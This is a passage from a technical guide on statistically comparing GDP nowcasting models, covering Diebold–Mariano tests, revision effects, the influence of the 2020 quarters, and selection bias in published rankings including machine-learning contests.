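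Revised inputs need a separate check because they change the nowcasts themselves. Each model's nowcasts move by a different amount, so the changes don't cancel when the models are compared, and the tester has to run both models again. To compare MAEs against a new outcome, the tester only needs to rescore the stored nowcasts.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

A lower score may be luck. The standard check comes from *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It works as follows for squared errors:

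1. For each quarter, subtract one model's squared error from the other's: d(t) = e(a,t)² − e(b,t)².
2. Average these differences over the n quarters to get d̄.
3. Calculate their variance, V. Forecasts made h quarters ahead have overlapping errors, so for them V also includes twice the autocovariances of d(t) up to lag h − 1.
4. Divide the average by its standard error: DM = d̄ / √(V/n).
5. If DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96, reject at the 5% level the hypothesis that the two models have the same expected loss.

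To compare MAEs, the tester uses absolute errors in the first step.

In small samples this procedure finds a difference too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which multiplies DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and takes the threshold from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 40 quarters and h = 1, the factor is 0.987 and the threshold rises to 2.02.

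Suppose model A has an RMSE of 0.9 over 40 quarters and model B has an RMSE of 1.0. Their errors are normally distributed, independent over time and have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The average difference in squared errors is 0.81 − 1.00 = −0.19. The differences have a standard deviation of about 1.11, so the standard error of their average is 0.18. The Diebold-Mariano statistic, corrected for small samples, is −1.07, well short of the two-sided 5% threshold of −2.02. A 10% lower RMSE over ten years could therefore easily be due to chance. If A's RMSE were 0.8, the statistic would be −2.07 and the difference would be just significant.

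The table gives the smallest lead in RMSE that passes the test under the same assumptions.

| Correlation between the models' errors | 40 quarters | 100 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 6% |

Similar models need a smaller lead because the same surprises affect both and largely cancel out in d(t). Most nowcasting models share indicators, so the lower rows are usually the relevant ones. Real errors often have fatter tails than the normal distribution, which makes the required lead larger. Even a model whose true lead equals the lead the table requires will pass the test only about half the time, so a failed test doesn't show that two models are equally good.

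### Estimated models and data revisions

The Diebold–Mariano test takes the two lists of errors as given. Diebold wrote in 2015 that its purpose was to compare forecasts, not models. Most people who use it, though, want to compare models, and a model's coefficients are uncertain estimates. When forecasters fit the model by least squares and score it by squared error, they can normally ignore this uncertainty in large samples, because the nowcast errors are uncorrelated with the model's predictors.

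Todd Clark and Michael McCracken showed in *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data* (2009) that predictable revisions break this condition. The mismatch between revised estimation data and newly released figures keeps the errors correlated with the predictors, however long the sample is. Uncertainty about the coefficients then affects the variance of d̄, but the usual V does not include this effect. Clark and McCracken add the missing terms. If revisions are pure news, these terms are zero and the ordinary test is valid in large samples.

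Clark and McCracken also treat the case in which one model contains the other, for example an equation with past GDP growth and the same equation with a business survey added. If the survey is useless, the two equations become identical as the sample grows, so both d̄ and its variance shrink towards zero and the normal distribution no longer applies. The larger equation also tends to have a slightly higher squared error, because it has to estimate a coefficient whose true value is zero. As a result, the ordinary test too rarely shows that an added indicator improves the nowcast. Predictable revisions change the distribution of the test statistic again, and Clark and McCracken derive the distribution for that case.

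Few nowcasting studies use these corrections. They matter most for countries such as Peru, where revisions are clearly predictable, and less for US GDP.

None of these tests can compare two maximum errors. They rely on averages, which become more stable as quarters accumulate, and they work for RMSE because it is the square root of an average. MaxE is not an average, so the tester has no series d(t) whose variance to calculate. A difference in MaxE describes only the quarters in the sample, and a tester should report it without a significance level.

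### Recessions and 2020

Siliverstovs found that the New York Fed's model had a mean squared error (MSE) about 90% lower than that of the historical mean in recessions, but was at best equally accurate in expansions. The table compares the two MSEs, using BEA's second estimate as the outcome.

| Nowcast made | Expansions only | 2002Q1–2019Q4 | 2002Q1–2020Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks before the release | +72% | +17% | −5% |
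| 10 weeks before | +28% | −31% | −82% |
| In the week of the release | −2% | −55% | −69% |

In expansions, the model's squared error ten weeks before the release was 28% higher than that of a constant. Someone reading only the right-hand column would wrongly conclude that the model is useful at that point in any quarter.

This result depends on a few quarters. When nowcasts are scored against the advance estimate, the seven quarters of the 2007–2009 recession account for 94% of the model's total advantage in the release week up to 2019. When they are scored against the September 2020 vintage, those quarters account for more than 100% of it. For nowcasts made 20 weeks ahead, the historical mean was more accurate than the model over the first 73 quarters, but less accurate once the 74th, 2020Q2, was included.

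The same quarter also made the nowcasts appear to get worse as new data arrived. With 2020 included, the model's MSE against the advance estimate rose from 3.2 nine weeks before the release to 6.8 in the release week. Without 2020, it fell from 2.5 to 1.7 over the same weeks. In May 2020 the model's nowcast happened to be close to the eventual fall of about 32%, but its later nowcasts showed too small a fall.

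Plotting the running total of d(t) from the first quarter onwards shows such cases. A steady slope means that one model was regularly better, while a single jump means that one quarter accounts for most of the difference. Siliverstovs also sorts the quarters by the size of d(t), starting with the smallest, and recalculates the relative MSE as each one is added. If the ratio stays near 1 until the last few quarters, the model's lead depends on those quarters.

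The Diebold–Mariano test gives some protection against a lead that rests on a few quarters. In the earlier example, where one quarter out of 40 gave a model a relative RMSE of 0.24, the corrected statistic is exactly 1 in absolute value, however large the benchmark's miss, because a single quarter raises the average difference and its standard error in proportion. If three quarters out of 40 account for the lead, the statistic can reach at most 1.78. At least four quarters must contribute before a lead can be significant at the 5% level, and if they all come from one recession, they are hardly independent of each other.

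Dutch data show how this works in practice. van Rooijen, van Dijk and de Winter (2025), in *Designing a Nowcasting Model for GDP Growth*, compared a factor model with the average forecast of private-sector economists, collected by the firm Consensus Economics. These are the results for estimates made about two weeks before the first release:

| Period | Quarters | RMSE of economists / RMSE of model |
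|---|---|---|
| 2013Q3–2023Q3 | 41 | 0.68 |
| The same without 2020Q1–2020Q3 | 38 | 1.49 |
| 2013Q3–2019Q4 | 26 | 1.35 |

The economists' RMSE was 32% lower than the model's over the whole period but 49% higher when three quarters of 2020 were excluded. These two ratios imply that at least 79% of the model's total squared error fell in those three quarters.

van Rooijen and colleagues report Diebold–Mariano tests, in which the model's lead is significant at the 5% level in both periods without the 2020 crisis. Their test is one-sided and can only show that a competitor is worse than the model, so the economists' lead over the full period could not have registered. A two-sided test would not have found it significant either, since only three quarters produced it. The table of results also has slips. It marks one competitor as significantly worse although its RMSE is 2% lower than the model's.

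The model's lead in normal times is probably overstated as well. The economists forecast in real time, while the model used data downloaded in January 2024. Their survey also closed about seven weeks before the model's last estimate. The comparison still supports the main conclusion about 2020, because the economists did better then despite both disadvantages.

A model that matches a simple average in expansions and beats it in recessions is worth running, but the evidence for such a gain comes from only one or two recessions. An evaluation that reports scores for recessions should also report them for expansions, because a model that always predicted a slump would do well in recessions.

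### Choosing the best of many models

A test of two models assumes that the tester chose them before seeing the scores. If the tester instead picks the best of twenty models, the simplest correction is to divide the significance level by twenty. With 40 quarters and a correlation of 0.8, this raises the lead needed at the 5% level from 19% to 35%. The correction is too strict when the models resemble each other. Halbert White's "reality check" of 2000 handles that case better. It resamples the quarters many times to estimate how large the best model's lead would be if no model were truly better than the benchmark.

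These corrections work only if the tester counts every model tried. Van Rooijen and colleagues estimated 360 versions of their model and used the errors from 2013 to 2023 to choose the number of factors, the data set and the treatment of outliers. They then compared the chosen design with its competitors over the same years, without adjusting their significance levels for the 360 versions. The problem is milder than it would be with 360 unrelated models, because the versions were closely related and the final design averages two of them, but the published lead is still likely to shrink in new data.

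Holding back some quarters for the final comparison would avoid the problem. But splitting only 40 quarters of GDP growth leaves few for either choosing the model or scoring it, which is presumably why many studies skip this step.

### Recent contests with machine learning

The same questions apply to comparisons of econometric models with machine learning. *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, compares both kinds in six countries. *The Big Macro Nowcasting Ranking*, a web page, ranks methods for US GDP. *Nowcasting Real GDP Growth in The Bahamas* (Saboin, Guerrero and Mazzocca, 2026) combines a very large number of models for the Inter-American Development Bank.

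| | Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn | *The Big Macro Nowcasting Ranking* | Saboin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test period | 2018Q1–2024Q1 | January 2003–March 2021 | 2022Q2–2024Q2 |
| Quarters | 25 | 73 | 9 |
| Input data | Revised, no publication delays | Downloaded series with imitated delays | Downloaded series with imitated delays |
| Scores | RMSE | RMSE, MAE | RMSE |
| Models | 22 per country | 85 | 1,858 per nowcast date |
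| Winner | Econometric models in four countries, linear machine learning in two | Averages of many linear regressions | The average of the better half |
| Selection on the test period | Yes, at least in part | Only by readers who pick the top entry | Yes |

The IMF paper assumes that every monthly indicator is complete when the quarter ends, so it tests how well models estimate GDP from complete data. The table shows the RMSEs of four of its models in percentage points. Bridge equations regress GDP growth on quarterly averages of monthly indicators, and ARIMA is the benchmark.

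| Country | ARIMA | Bridge equation | Dynamic factor model | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| France | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| India | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Mauritius | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Türkiye | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Vietnam | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The paper rounds these scores to whole percentage points, which leaves the bridge equation and the elastic net tied in four of the six countries. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn conclude that econometric models tend to outperform machine-learning methods. Their procedure helped both kinds of model. For each machine-learning method, they report the lower of two test RMSEs, one with monthly data averaged over the quarter and one with each month as a separate variable. For the econometric models, they chose the indicators by judgment and by adding and dropping variables until the RMSE was lowest, but they don't specify the period for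 that RMSE. If they used the test period, the econometric models had the larger advantage.

The best model also depends on the period. For Türkiye, the elastic net was best from 2018, but in the calmer years from 2012 to 2017 a bridge equation was best and a random forest was second best.

The paper's separate scores for 2020Q1 to 2022Q4 are not reliable. For India, the dynamic factor model has an RMSE of 10 points over those twelve quarters but 2 points over all 25 quarters. Twelve quarters with an RMSE of 10 would alone make the full-period RMSE at least 6.9, so the two sets of scores cannot come from the same nowcasts.

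The finding that simple methods beat complex ones is better supported than the ranking of the two camps. Linear machine-learning methods did better than neural networks and tree-based methods in nearly every country, and the paper's simulations mostly gave the same result. GDP series are short, so a flexible model can easily fit the noise in them.

*The Big Macro Nowcasting Ranking* scores each method by its RMSE relative to that of an equation with one lag of GDP growth. It then ranks the methods by their average relative RMSE over five horizons, from the current quarter to four quarters ahead.

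| Method | Current quarter | Average of five horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Bagging (averages regressions fitted to resampled data) | 0.728 | 0.925 |
| Complete subset regressions (averages small regressions) | 0.707 | 0.925 |
| Factor equation with preselected indicators | 0.745 | 0.932 |
| Random walk | 0.839 | 0.947 |
| Best neural network (LSTM) for the current quarter | 0.844 | 0.947 |

Bagging ranks first by 0.0002. For the nowcast alone, complete subset regressions beat it by 3%. With 73 quarters and errors correlated at 0.95, a lead would need to be about 7% to be distinguishable from chance, and the quarters of 2020 probably raise that threshold. The ranking includes no significance tests and no scores that exclude 2020. The evaluation is labelled "real-time" in the heading, but it uses downloaded series with simulated publication delays.

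The ranking is good evidence that the leading methods improve on forecasts based on past GDP growth, but it doesn't reliably show which of them is best. The distinction between the two groups of methods also matters little among the top performers. The top two methods both average linear regressions, and the factor equation, a standard econometric tool, ranks fifth for the current quarter.

An earlier study, *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (Hopp, 2022), tested twelve methods on US GDP and found different winners, LSTM neural networks and Bayesian vector autoregressions. In the later ranking, all six versions of the LSTM are less accurate than a random walk for the current quarter. The networks, data and test periods all differ. Hopp chose the recession of the early 1980s, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, so the results mainly describe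 performance in crises.

The Bahamas study is the clearest case of selection on the test period. Saboin and colleagues combined sets of variables, data treatments and eleven estimation methods into 1,858 nowcasts for each of five dates around every quarter. They calculated each nowcast's RMSE over nine test quarters, discarded those above the median, and averaged the remaining RMSEs over the same nine quarters. The average was 0.72 points, compared with 1.01 for the benchmark, a set of 17 indicators chosen by experts.

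The filter explains some of this gain. An RMSE from nine quarters has a standard error of about 24% of its value. If all the nowcasts were equally good and their errors independent, keeping the better half would lower the average RMSE by about 19% through luck alone. The actual errors are far from independent, so luck lowered the average by less, and some of the discarded nowcasts were bad rather than unlucky, with RMSEs above 9 points.

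The larger problem is that the experts' benchmark did not go through the filter. Its RMSE of 1.01 is an average over ten estimation methods, whose RMSEs range from 0.54 to 1.77. Averaging only the best five gives 0.67, below the filtered nowcasts' 0.72. The study therefore shows that discarding poor models after the fact lowers the average error, but not that automatic variable selection beats the experts' list. A fair test would freeze the filter now and score both sets of nowcasts on the quarters after 2024Q2.

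### What a comparison table must state

Readers can judge a ranking only if they know how the tester produced it. The table lists what they need to know, using GDPNow's live record as an example.

| Fact | GDPNow's live record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | BEA's first release | A different release can reverse a small lead |
| Input vintage | Data available on each date | Revised inputs help some models more than others |
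| Nowcast dates | Last update before the release | A later nowcast uses more data |
| Sample | 2011Q3–2025Q2, 56 quarters, including 2020 | A few crisis quarters can decide the order |
| Number of models tried | One, published as it ran | The best of many models owes part of its lead to luck |
| Date of the largest error | 2020Q3, −3.9 points | Readers can check whether that quarter drives the RMSE |

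The reported number of models should include those the tester tried and dropped. A study that estimated 360 versions but published results for only one should report that it tried 360.
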